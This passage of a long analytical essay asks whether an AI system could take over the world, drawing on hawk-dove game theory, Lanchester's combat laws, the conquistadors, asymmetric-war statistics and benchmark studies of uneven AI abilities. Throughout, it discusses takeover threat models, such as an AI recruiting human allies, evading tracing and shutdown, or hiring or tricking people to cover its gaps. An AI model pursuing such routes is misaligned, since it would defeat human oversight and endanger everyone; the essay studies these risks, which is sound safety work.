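When the harm from an injury (*C*) exceeds the value of the food (*V*), hawks and doves do equally well if the share of hawks, *h*, equals *V* ÷ *C*. If the food's value is 2 and the injury's harm is 10, the population settles at 20% hawks, and most animals avoid fights.

The reader adds that intelligence can even be a handicap in such games. If two drivers race towards each other and one visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve, however clever that driver is. A person or government that credibly commits to fighting back might deter a more intelligent AI system in the same way.

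But this all depends on *C*. If one side can attack from a safe distance, it risks less by fighting, so its *C* falls. Once *C* is below *V*, playing hawk is always the better strategy. Other readers of the post suggest that humans crossed a threshold when they made weapons better than any animal's teeth or claws. Spears and bows made it much less dangerous to attack a lion, even though they did not make people stronger than one. An AI system would have crossed a similar threshold if it could do harm without risking much itself, but not if people could easily trace it and switch it off.

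### Culture and individual intelligence

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* supports Katja Grace's point that human power comes from shared knowledge. It argues that people succeeded because they accumulate culture, meaning tools, skills and habits that each generation learns from the one before. Another reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* summarizes Henrich's book as saying that chimpanzees match or beat people in some tests of working memory and quick reactions, but people are far better at learning from each other.

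Henrich supports this with cases of European explorers who died in places where local people lived well. In the 1840s, for example, everyone on John Franklin's British expedition died in the Canadian Arctic, where Inuit families raised children. Franklin's men were no less intelligent than the Inuit, but they lacked knowledge that the Inuit had built up over many generations, and no individual could have worked it all out in time. Societies can also lose such knowledge. Some isolated ones lost the ability to make complex things such as boats after their populations became too small to maintain the skill.

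The timing of human success also fits Henrich's argument. Seventy thousand years ago there were perhaps a few hundred thousand people, and most of the growth since then came after the invention of farming. The writer David Chapman says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that their later rise came from culture, not better brains. That seems right about the last few thousand years, but it is probably too strong about the distant past if hominins were already driving large carnivores to extinction in East Africa. Those hominins had tools, though, and presumably taught each other to use them, so the fossils do not show that brains could have driven the carnivores extinct without culture.

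One reader of the post extends the earlier argument to culture, saying that humans have already crossed the threshold that mattered and that AI could improve only the speed. Other readers reply that speed might be enough. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while copying an AI system might take minutes. One of these readers imagines being awake for only one day each month while everyone else carries on as normal, and says such a person would soon be hopelessly out of date.

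The reply is good because AI systems did not have to build a culture from nothing. They learned from what people had already written, and no human could read more than a tiny part of it. So Henrich's argument, like Grace's, does little to rule out a takeover by a large population of AI systems.

But AI systems inherit only the part of human culture that somebody has recorded. The same reader who summarizes Henrich doubts that the most advanced methods would have achieved much in 1950, when there was no internet to learn from. Readers disagree about whether AI systems would struggle with skills that people normally learn through years of practice beside an expert. One expects that they would not, since they could record exactly what they did and compare it with the result. They would still need many attempts in the right place. A system that had read every repair manual might still have to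 persuade people to help it, just as an explorer with a good library might need the local people's help to survive the winter.

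## Terrain and superior force in military history

In a war between humans, neither side belongs to a more intelligent species, so any advantage has to come from weapons, training, numbers, allies or position. The same kind of army has often fought in very different places, which lets us look for cases where an advantage disappeared when the place changed.

### The same soldiers in the open and in a pass

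Suppose 100 elite soldiers fight 300 ordinary ones, and each elite soldier kills five times as fast as an ordinary soldier. In *Aircraft in Warfare*, the English engineer Lanchester (1916) derived two rules for working out who should win.

The first rule is for open ground and modern guns, where everyone can shoot at everyone. Let *e* be the number of elite soldiers still fighting, *n* the number of ordinary soldiers, and *k* the number of enemies that one ordinary soldier kills per minute. Then

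elite losses per minute = *k* × *n*

ordinary losses per minute = 5*k* × *e*

At these rates, 5*e*² and *n*² both fall by 10*k* × *e* × *n* per minute, so their difference stays constant. The side with the larger value at the start will therefore still have people left when the other has none. This makes a side's strength its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger army fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots among more people.

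In a narrow pass, only a few soldiers from each side can fight at once, and the rest wait behind them. The ordinary army still loses five soldiers for every elite soldier it kills, but its extra numbers no longer make it kill faster. An army's strength is then its soldiers' effectiveness multiplied by their number.

| Place | Elite strength | Ordinary strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground (square law) | 5 × 100² = 50,000 | 1 × 300² = 90,000 | Ordinary soldiers win, with 200 left |
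| Narrow pass (linear law) | 5 × 100 = 500 | 1 × 300 = 300 | Elite soldiers win, with 40 left |

The two armies are the same in both rows. Outnumbered three to one, the elite soldiers need to be more than three times as effective as their enemies to win in the pass, and more than nine times as effective to win in the open. If they were twenty times as effective, they would win in both places, and the terrain would affect only their losses. General superiority is therefore possible in this model, but it takes an enormous lead against a much larger enemy. A force outnumbered 100 to one would have to be more than 10,000 times as effective to win in the open.

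Under the square law, an army also loses strength by splitting up. Lanchester calculates that 1,000 soldiers facing an equally good army of 1,000 split into two halves can destroy both halves, one after the other, and lose only 293 soldiers. Governments that responded to a hostile AI system one at a time might make the same mistake.

Distance can matter as much as the shape of the ground. Lanchester imagined 100 machine-gunners, each with the firepower of 16 riflemen, against 1,200 riflemen. At long range, both sides fire into a general area, so the linear law applies and the gunners win by 1,600 to 1,200. If the riflemen get close enough to aim at individual gunners, the square law applies. Even if half of them die on the way, their strength is 600² = 360,000 against the gunners' 16 × 100² = 160,000. Lanchester concluded, with some surprise, that riflemen might need to close in on machine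 guns whatever their losses. He wrote this in October 1914, and in the trench warfare that followed, many attacks never got that close.

### How well the laws fit real fights

In *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) tested the idea with ants. An Australian meat ant always beats the much smaller Argentine ant in a duel. The researchers put 20 meat ants in a plastic container with up to 200 Argentine ants. Fewer meat ants died in containers that had narrow wooden strips glued to the floor.

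*Ant warfare*, by Lymbery and colleagues, also describes battles in the video game Age of Empires II. On an open map, a small army of knights could defeat up to 50 weaker swordsmen. On a map with water barriers, nine knights could kill up to 70. The barriers helped the knights, but enough swordsmen would presumably still have won.

Lanchester's laws fit human battles much less well. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, write that Lanchester's equations had led to more than 700 theoretical developments in over ninety years, yet nobody had validated them for complex land battles. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, used daily records from both Second World War battles. None of the basic laws fitted well, and with suitable constants they all gave about the same result. *Attrition Models of the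 Ardennes Campaign* (1998) found that neither the linear nor the square law fits the whole Ardennes campaign. Horwood, MacKay and Price find that the square law does not suit air combat especially well, although Lanchester expected it to, and that attack and defence in the air follow different patterns.

The laws fit poorly partly because soldiers are not always shooting. For most of the battle of Kursk, the Germans' daily use of small-arms ammunition was unrelated to how many German soldiers were fighting. The laws also leave out retreat, hiding, hunger, fear and changing sides.

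Another analysis of Kursk, which Pincombe and colleagues summarize, divided the battle into phases by whether the Germans were attacking prepared defences, attacking hasty ones, holding off counterattacks or withdrawing. Each of Lanchester's laws could then account for about 80% of the variation in daily losses, but so could a model that ignored force sizes and used only the average losses in each phase. This is weak evidence, because two weeks of fighting split into four phases is easy to fit, but it suggests that the circumstances of the fighting mattered more than daily force sizes.

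The laws are therefore no use for predicting a war with AI, but they do show that it may be impossible to say which side is stronger without specifying where they will fight.

### Small forces that conquered empires

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks people overestimate how large a lead a small force needs. Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk given in 2020, criticizes a simple model of takeover. In that model, an AI system starts in a laboratory with almost no resources, so it would need godlike technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. He offers three counterexamples from the early sixteenth century:

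- Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513.
- Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with about a thousandth as many soldiers as the Aztec capital had, and overthrew the Aztec Empire.
- Francisco Pizarro, who set out in about 1530 and conquered the Inca Empire.

The conquistadors had better technology than their enemies, but the advantage was not overwhelming. Their early guns took about two minutes to reload, so they fought mostly with swords. Many of the Spaniards in Mexico gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Cortés's force was nearly destroyed several times.

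Kokotajlo argues that conquest is largely a matter of diplomacy. The conqueror persuades some people to obey, wins a battle with their help, and uses the victory to gain more allies for the next one. (An AI system might recruit people in a similar way.) He suspects that the Europeans were good at this because they had practised. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Portugal had spent a century building forts around Africa, while the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with invaders from overseas. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use his equipment and then gone home, even though they would have known the country far better than he did.

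By Kokotajlo's account, native allies eventually made up 98% of Cortés's army. The defeat of the Aztecs is therefore much better evidence that 500 people can end up in charge of a coalition that defeats an empire than that 500 people can defeat one by themselves. This is still worrying, because an AI system in the same position would need an advantage only in dealing with people, not in fighting.

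Critics of the argument, including Matthew Barnett, think it underrates disease. Smallpox, measles and typhus killed enormous numbers of people in the Americas, who had no immunity to them. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Afonso. He also argues that even if disease reduced an empire's strength by 90%, a force that would have been outmatched 10,000 to 1 would still be outmatched 1,000 to 1. Barnett disagrees with this arithmetic because a society that has lost nine-tenths of its people may also have lost its chain of command, and could have far less than a tenth of its former strength. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that his argument held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading three history books.

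Barnett's objection seems right about the arithmetic, since nobody knows how quickly an empire's power falls as its people die. But disease also killed many of the Spaniards' allies, so it did not purely favor the Spaniards. The advantage of immunity also depended on the place. In tropical Africa, fevers killed Europeans so quickly that they could hardly stay, let alone conquer.

### Places where the same methods failed

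Three successes don't show how often such attempts succeed. Kokotajlo denies having picked convenient cases, partly because he predicted that a third example would exist and then found Afonso after about 20 minutes of searching, but he was searching for another success. When someone at the talk asked about conquistadors who failed, he mentioned perhaps six to twelve parties that starved while wandering the Americas, and guessed that there had been failed attempts on India. He said he didn't know the full answer for the rest of the world.

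In *Power over Peoples* (2010), a history of Western conquest, Daniel Headrick describes several failures. Portuguese sailing ships had the advantage in the Indian Ocean for a century but could not overcome Muslim galleys in the Red Sea. The weapons and methods that Spain had used in Mexico and Peru did not work in Chile or Africa. Headrick argues that a technology works only in a particular environment, and that the people under attack may respond in ways the attackers don't expect.

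The environment could plausibly have had this effect. A sailing ship needs wind and room to turn, while a galley can row through a calm. Pizarro defeated the Incas partly by kidnapping their emperor, a method that works only against a people with a central ruler. Kokotajlo himself points out that the Americas had no other empires on the scale of the Aztecs' and Incas'. A people with no single ruler and no central tax system may be harder to conquer than an empire, because invaders cannot make everyone obey by capturing one person or institution. If so, the more organized a society is, the easier it could be for a small group of outsiders to take over, and modern states are highly organized.

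The political scientist Jason Sharman questions whether early European expansion was a military success. *Myths of military revolution* (2018) criticizes the theory that constant war at home had given Europeans better armies, which then conquered the world. Armies in Europe were huge, with ranks of musketeers who fired together while men with pikes protected them. The expeditions overseas were tiny and almost never fought that way. Sharman argues that these expeditions succeeded before the Industrial Revolution because they found local allies and especially because they deferred to powerful non-Western states.

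In Asia, this meant Europeans ruled the sea while Asian empires ruled the land. Traders had to show respect to the local rulers before they could open a trading post. On this view, Afonso took ports and sea routes, which mattered less to the rulers of Asia's great land powers. He did not defeat those powers, and they remained far stronger than Portugal on their own ground. Headrick similarly concludes that politics, technology and geography together produced a stalemate in Asian waters for three centuries, as quoted in a review of his book in the journal Connections.

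Sharman and Kokotajlo agree that allies were important, but Sharman's evidence makes Afonso a poor precedent for taking over the world. Afonso's superiority in one environment made Portugal rich but did not give it control of other environments.

Sharman probably understates European strength. The division between sea and land lasted a long time, but it eventually ended. At Plassey in 1757, the British East India Company won partly because the commander of the enemy army had agreed to change sides. The Company went on to collect taxes in Bengal, and by the 1790s it had more revenue than any other power in India. Its command of the sea then helped it annex Mysore, whose rulers had tried to build a navy.

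### How steamboats, quinine and rifles removed the barriers

In the nineteenth century, industrial inventions opened up many of the places where Europeans had failed. Headrick concentrates on three kinds:

- Steam engines let boats travel against the wind and current, so that soldiers and guns could go far up rivers that had stopped sailing ships.
- Quinine, a drug that reduces fever, let Europeans survive in the tropics once factories could supply enough of it.
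- Rifled guns, steel cannon and machine guns gave small forces a large advantage over people who lacked them.

Each invention removed a different barrier. A steamboat would have been of little use in Central Africa if its crew had died of malaria, and healthy soldiers with slow muskets might still have lost. Headrick calls the inventions "necessary but not sufficient" for Western success. The book's reviewer in Connections finds mistakes, including a map of Africa's colonial empires that is wrong in almost every detail, but considers its overall conclusions right.

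This history is good evidence for the view that general superiority wins in the end. An accurate list of the places Europeans could not conquer in 1700 would have been long, and much of it would have been out of date by 1900. A list of environments where AI systems do badly could go out of date in the same way, and much faster if AI systems could invent their own equivalents of quinine and the steamboat.

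But Europeans took a very long time to remove the barriers. Portuguese ships began exploring the African coast in the 1430s, roughly 400 years before steamboats changed the situation. Europeans also had their own secure countries and factories, where inventors could work for generations without interruption. An AI system that had to hide from its owners would not have a secure place to do this kind of work.

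Other societies could also copy a stronger power's methods. Japan faced much stronger Western powers in the 1850s and modernized its army and economy without losing its independence. In Ethiopia, according to Headrick, overconfident invaders squandered their technological advantage. People who watched AI systems become dangerous in one environment might, like Japan, prepare in the others if they had enough time.

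Not every new invention helped attackers everywhere. Overwhelming American air power did not assure success in Iraq or Afghanistan. Aircrews can destroy a bridge from a great height, but they can't identify which people crossing it are insurgents. Headrick argues that uncritical reliance on bombing helps to lose wars surprisingly often.

### Two centuries of unequal wars

Individual examples can support almost any conclusion about strong and weak armies, so some researchers have counted wars instead. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), the political scientist Ivan Arreguin-Toft studied about 200 wars since 1800 in which one side was much stronger than the other. The stronger side won 71.5% of them, but its share of victories fell from 88% in 1800–1849 to 80% in 1850–1899, 65% in 1900–1949 and 49% in 1950–1999.

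Arreguin-Toft measured strength by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces. He counted a war as unequal if the stronger side's figure was about ten times the weaker side's, and halved the stronger side's figure because great powers have other commitments. A country needs only 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent to reach the tenfold threshold, so the advantage can be less overwhelming than it sounds. The measure also leaves out technology. The wars are therefore better evidence about the effects of size than about the kind of lead in skill that AI systems might have.

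He attributes the defeats to the two sides using different approaches. An army uses a direct approach when it tries to destroy the enemy's forces in battle, and an indirect approach when it tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight, through guerrilla warfare or deliberate attacks on civilians. An army that wants a decisive battle can't easily get one from guerrillas, so the war drags on. The weaker side is usually fighting to survive, while the stronger side can withdraw and often eventually does.

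A review of the book by Adrien Schu for the French Ministry of Defence gives the results for the wars that Arreguin-Toft could classify:

| Approaches | Number of wars | Won by stronger side | Won by weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same (both direct or both indirect) | 151 | 76.8% | 23.2% |
| Opposite (one direct, one indirect) | 22 | 36.4% | 63.6% |

The difference is large, but the second row contains only 22 wars, of which the stronger side won eight. If it had won three more of them, the row would have been evenly split. The weaker side won 35 wars in the first row and 14 in the second, so most of its victories came in wars where, according to the theory, the stronger side should have had the advantage.

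Schu also points out that the weaker side's share of victories in same-approach wars rose from 7% in 1800–1849 to 32% in 1950–2003, so something other than a mismatch of approaches must have been helping weaker sides. Schu adds that the two wars Arreguin-Toft examines most closely fit his theory badly. In Vietnam, American forces had largely beaten the communist guerrillas by the end, and in Afghanistan the Soviet army seriously damaged many rebel groups once it turned to brutality, yet both superpowers gave up. Schu concludes that the outcome in Vietnam depended on which side was more willing to continue. It is hard to know how willing an AI system would be, since it would have no voters or grieving families to answer to, but its owners might.

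In *Rage against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. States won about 81% of them before the First World War and only about 40% afterwards. Lyall and Wilson attribute this decline to mechanization. Nineteenth-century soldiers travelled on foot or on horseback and had to deal with local people every day, for example to get food. Soldiers in armoured vehicles bring their supplies with them and learn much less about the local population. They may then be unable to distinguish insurgents from everyone else, so they punish the wrong people and create more insurgents. Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. Separately, they found that states lost more often when they were foreign occupiers or when the insurgents had outside help.

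If Lyall and Wilson are right, the same vehicles made an army stronger against other armies and weaker in a village, which would be a clear case of environment-relative advantage. But other researchers have since disputed their explanation. Mechanization spread during the same decades as nationalism, radio and cheap automatic weapons, so their effects are difficult to separate.

Lyall and Wilson also found no support for the popular idea that rough terrain helps insurgents, which is a reason not to take the narrow pass too literally. Guerrillas have fought in cities as well as in mountains, so their strategy does not depend on rough terrain. They need somewhere to hide, and neighbours who won't betray them can hide them as well as a forest can. An AI system might know more than a soldier in a tank about where guerrillas are hiding if it could read everyone's messages, or less if people stopped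 writing things down.

These figures cover only the conflicts that somebody chose to fight. They leave out the stronger side's victories over weak countries that surrendered as soon as they were threatened, which makes strength look less useful than it is. They also leave out any strong country that decided not to invade because it expected to lose, which makes strength look more useful than it is. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the percentages can't serve as odds for a future conflict.

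### Strength at a distance

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed that a country is strongest at home and can use less of its strength the further away it fights, because soldiers and supplies have to travel. He called this the loss-of-strength gradient.

Suppose country A has a strength of 100 at home and country B has 60. They are 8,000 km apart, and each loses 10 for every 1,000 km it moves from home. If A attacks B's capital, it arrives with

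100 − (10 × 8) = 20, against 60 for B

So A loses, although it is the stronger country. Both countries have a strength of 40 at a point 6,000 km from A and 2,000 km from B, and each is stronger on its own side of that point. If A built bases along the route and halved its losses from distance, it would arrive at B's capital with 60, matching B's strength there.

Boulding thought distance was becoming less important because transport had become cheaper and missiles could fly further, though at least one later scholar disagrees. Software loses almost no strength over distance, since a program can act on a computer on the other side of the world nearly as easily as on one in the next room. But physical equipment, such as a replacement electrical transformer, still has to travel by road. An AI system could therefore be at full strength everywhere on the internet but weak wherever it has to act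 beyond the network, even a few metres from the nearest cable.

Distance also makes a conquered place harder to rule. One reader in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk estimates that large premodern empires tended to stop growing at around 60 million people. The Mongols reached about 110 million, and their empire split within a generation. Slow messages and quarrels over the succession probably contributed to the split. Copies of one AI system could send messages instantly and would not need an heir, so they might hold together a much larger empire than the Mongols could, provided they continued to agree.

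Another reader points out that the Spanish in Mexico didn't speak the local languages, so they began by leaving local rulers in place and using the existing empire's tribute system. Direct control took much longer, and the same reader dates the end of the last native rebellion to 1933, more than 400 years after Cortés landed. But Spain extracted huge amounts of silver and gold within a generation, which suggests that a conqueror can get most of what it wants from a place without controlling it very well.

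### Failing to govern and failing to destroy

Most of the defeats of strong armies in these studies were failures to govern. The United States could not get the government it wanted in Vietnam without greater sacrifices than Americans would accept, though it had enough nuclear weapons to kill almost everyone there. Moral and political objections and the risk of a wider war kept it from using them. Destroying the country would also have defeated its purpose, which was to have an ally there.

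Guerrillas rely on this kind of restraint. They can make a country not worth ruling, which defeats an enemy that wants taxes, trade or a friendly government from it. But they usually can't stop an enemy with modern weapons from destroying their towns. Arreguin-Toft's percentages are therefore weak evidence about an attacker that wants nothing from the population.

An AI system might not need to govern the people it defeated, but it would have to govern technicians for as long as it needed them to keep its power stations running. They could work slowly, hide what they knew or sabotage the equipment, as people under occupation have often done.

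## How uneven current AI systems are

A single number may describe an AI system's abilities badly, but the evidence seems to conflict. A model that beats its rivals on one test usually beats them on most others, as if it had more of one general ability. Yet the same model may be far better than people at one task and worse than them at another.

### Why scores rise together

Researchers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. To find patterns in the scores, they use factor analysis, a method that psychologists developed after Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. It looks for one or more hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for as much as possible of the variance, meaning the differences between test-takers. Suppose that *K* tests all have the same correlation *r* with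 each other, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that each test perfectly predicts the others. In the simplest version of the method, a single factor then accounts for this share of the variance:

share = (1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *K*

If five tests are uncorrelated, the first principal component explains 20% of the variance in their standardized scores, which is one test's share. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, it explains 60%. For it to explain 90%, the correlation would have to be about 0.88.

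The share is typically 40–60% for human mental tests, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). It is usually higher for AI models. Krakauer finds 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) finds 81.5% for 83 models across six kinds of creative work.

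*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that a general factor explains only about half of the variation in scores. This doesn't really contradict the other results, because the share tends to fall as the number of tests rises. If every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.5, the general factor would explain 60% of the variation with five tests but 52% with thirty. Epoch AI also had to estimate missing scores, as few models have been run on every test. All the main benchmarks, including those for science questions, programming and games, still had positive weights in the general factor.

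Some of this pattern exists only because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. In the same way, vocabulary and running speed rise together among schoolchildren of different ages, though neither improves the other. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell from 90% to 77%, which is still higher than the share for people. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and also warns that comparing models released years apart inflates such figures.

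The general factor may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the factor explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It explained only 64% among four models released since September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering, but four models are far too few to establish a trend.

### How models can improve together and stay uneven

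A general factor describes differences between models. It can't show that any model is equally good at everything, because the calculation starts by subtracting the models' average score on each test. The following invented scores show what this subtraction removes.

| | Proving theorems | Planning repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 10 |
| Model B | 70 | 15 |
| Model C | 90 | 20 |
| Person | 40 | 60 |

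Among the three models, scores on the two tests have a correlation of exactly 1, so one factor explains all of the variance. But every model is better than the person at proofs and much worse at planning repairs.

Real systems seem to follow this pattern. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for several AI systems and found that the systems differed in overall level of ability but had broadly the same strengths and weaknesses. Factual memory, language and social understanding were among the strongest abilities. The weakest included planning actions, working out the means to an end, and understanding that objects still exist when out of sight.

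The shared pattern of strengths and weaknesses matters for a takeover by many AI systems. In a human team, an engineer and a lawyer can cover for each other's weaknesses. AI systems that are all weak at the same things can't do this, however many there are. Karnofsky's argument from numbers avoids this problem only because he assumes that each copy can already do anything a remote worker can.

### Scorecards for separate abilities

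Another approach is to score each ability against a human standard. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It uses a leading theory of human intelligence to divide intelligence into ten abilities, and scores AI systems out of 10 on each.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
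| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

On Hendrycks and colleagues' scorecard, GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories, which most people do without trying. The scorecard measures weaknesses better than strengths, because full marks mean only that a model has reached the level of an educated adult. A model that passes a calculus exam and one that proves a famous conjecture could both get the full 10. The scorecard also leaves out physical skills.

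*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the points, since in people an extreme weakness in one ability usually causes serious problems overall. It therefore varies how much low scores count. One stricter average multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, which would give GPT-5 a total of zero because one of its scores, for memory, is zero. That seems too harsh for judging whether an AI system could be dangerous, because a weakness matters less when there is a way to work around it. People with amnesia can keep a diary, and an AI system can save notes to a file.

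In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues proposed a scorecard that would also show strengths. AI systems and a representative sample of adults would do the same tasks, and the scorecard would report the percentage of adults each system beats on each of ten abilities. Their paper profiles only imaginary systems, and they say that good tests are still largely missing for attention, learning, social understanding and metacognition (knowing what one knows).

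GPT-5's weakness at learning from experience had not obviously disappeared by mid-2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly play the complicated board game Earthborne Rangers. As of July, Epoch AI saw little evidence that the models learned from one game to the next.

### How long a task AI can manage

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compares abilities by the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person takes. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. On METR's software tasks, each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would therefore complete about 77% of 25-minute tasks but only about 35% of 200-minute ones.

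METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates time horizons for several kinds of work. The best models had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes on software, science questions and mathematics contests. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involved operating websites and desktop programs. A model that could handle a two-hour programming task might therefore handle only a one- to three-minute task on a website or in a desktop program.

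The gap in computer use was large but would not necessarily last. Horizons for both kinds of work were doubling at similar rates. A fiftyfold gap is log₂(50) ≈ 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was only about two years behind.

The time horizon for self-driving was doubling about every 20 months, compared with about every three months for one mathematics contest. If those rates continued for 20 months, the driving horizon would double and the mathematics horizon would grow about a hundredfold, so the ratio between them would grow about fiftyfold. Because both abilities would still improve, the general factor is compatible with AI systems becoming more uneven as they improve.

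These estimates are rough. METR had no human timings for many of the benchmarks, and it used a different method for self-driving. Even for software, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes figures above 16 hours as unreliable because METR has too few long tasks. As the strongest models pass that limit, METR can no longer measure precisely how far their software skills exceed their other abilities.

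### An index of jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure unevenness directly. For each task, they calculate how far a model is above or below people:

*z* = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. Morris and colleagues replace any *z* above 3 with 3, and any *z* below −3 with −3, so that one extreme result does not have too much influence. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's *z* values across all the tasks. A model that is equally far above people on every task gets 0, as does one equally far below them.

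| Model | Mathematics (*z*) | Visual puzzles (*z*) | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

By this measure, the newer model performs better and more evenly. Morris and colleagues present this only as an illustration of the method, since two tasks are too few to judge a model.

The limit of 3 hides how far a system surpasses the best humans, and winning a takeover from a weak starting position depends on the size of that lead. A system that was slightly better than the best humans at persuasion and vastly better at hacking could score 3 on both and appear to have perfectly even abilities.

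Morris and colleagues suggest that jagged systems may be less likely to escape human control than smooth ones. A system with serious gaps can't carry out a complicated plan alone, so it needs people to do the parts it is bad at. They also warn that a spike in AI research ability could start a cycle of self-improvement, and that an unexpected spike in finding software flaws could threaten banks and power grids before anyone had secured them. Both points seem right, but gaps protect people only if the gaps are in environments where an AI system would need to win, and only if it can't fill them by hiring or tricking people or by building something.

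### A profile for late 2026

AI systems are now far above human level in at least some areas of mathematics. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) presents a proof by OpenAI's models of the local smoothing conjecture, a conjecture about how waves focus that had been open since 1991. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a region can be if a needle can turn to point in every direction inside it. It covers every dimension, whereas human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

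Genewein and colleagues list other results, including a proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the proof came via Claude and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

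AI systems have also become very good at some unfamiliar puzzles. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark uses interactive games to test how efficiently a player learns something new. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100%, according to the Chinese news article *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (凤凰网, 2026). On the 25 public games, it took 64.1% fewer actions than the human baseline.

AI systems forecast about as well as skilled people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting website Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points, so adding weaker bots made the team worse. On a separate test, the Forecasting Research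 Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also finds no clear gap between AI and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events.

AI systems are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals and discussed their disagreements. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers strongly preferred one. Claude Fable 5, the best model, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

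This gap is real but easy to exaggerate. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed every answer would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20, so even Fable 5 may have been doing little better than guessing. Before discussing the proposals, the people agreed with each other only 53% of the time, and Baig and colleagues reached 77% partly by keeping only the clearest cases. The test also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which projects will succeed.

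Understanding what people want is another weakness. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often can't work out what the user wanted. 凤凰网 reports that Theo Browne, a programmer who tested the model early, called it OpenAI's worst release ever, though he praised its reviews of other models' work. 凤凰网 also mentions a test that ran for seven days without making progress.

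*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between verifiable tasks, where someone can check the answer, and open-ended tasks. This distinction fits the profile of current systems fairly well. A computer can check a Lean proof immediately, and people can check a forecast after weeks or months, but it may never become clear whether a rejected research proposal would have worked. Developers can have a model attempt a checkable task repeatedly and reinforce whatever succeeds, which is much harder when nobody can say what success would look like.

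Taking over the world would be an extremely open-ended task that nobody could practise in full, but many of its parts would give clear feedback, such as whether a stolen password works or a bank balance has grown. AI systems might therefore become very good at the individual steps of a takeover while remaining bad at choosing between plans. People who plan wars and coups are often bad at that too, so this weakness would not necessarily give humanity an advantage.

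### Whether the weaknesses last

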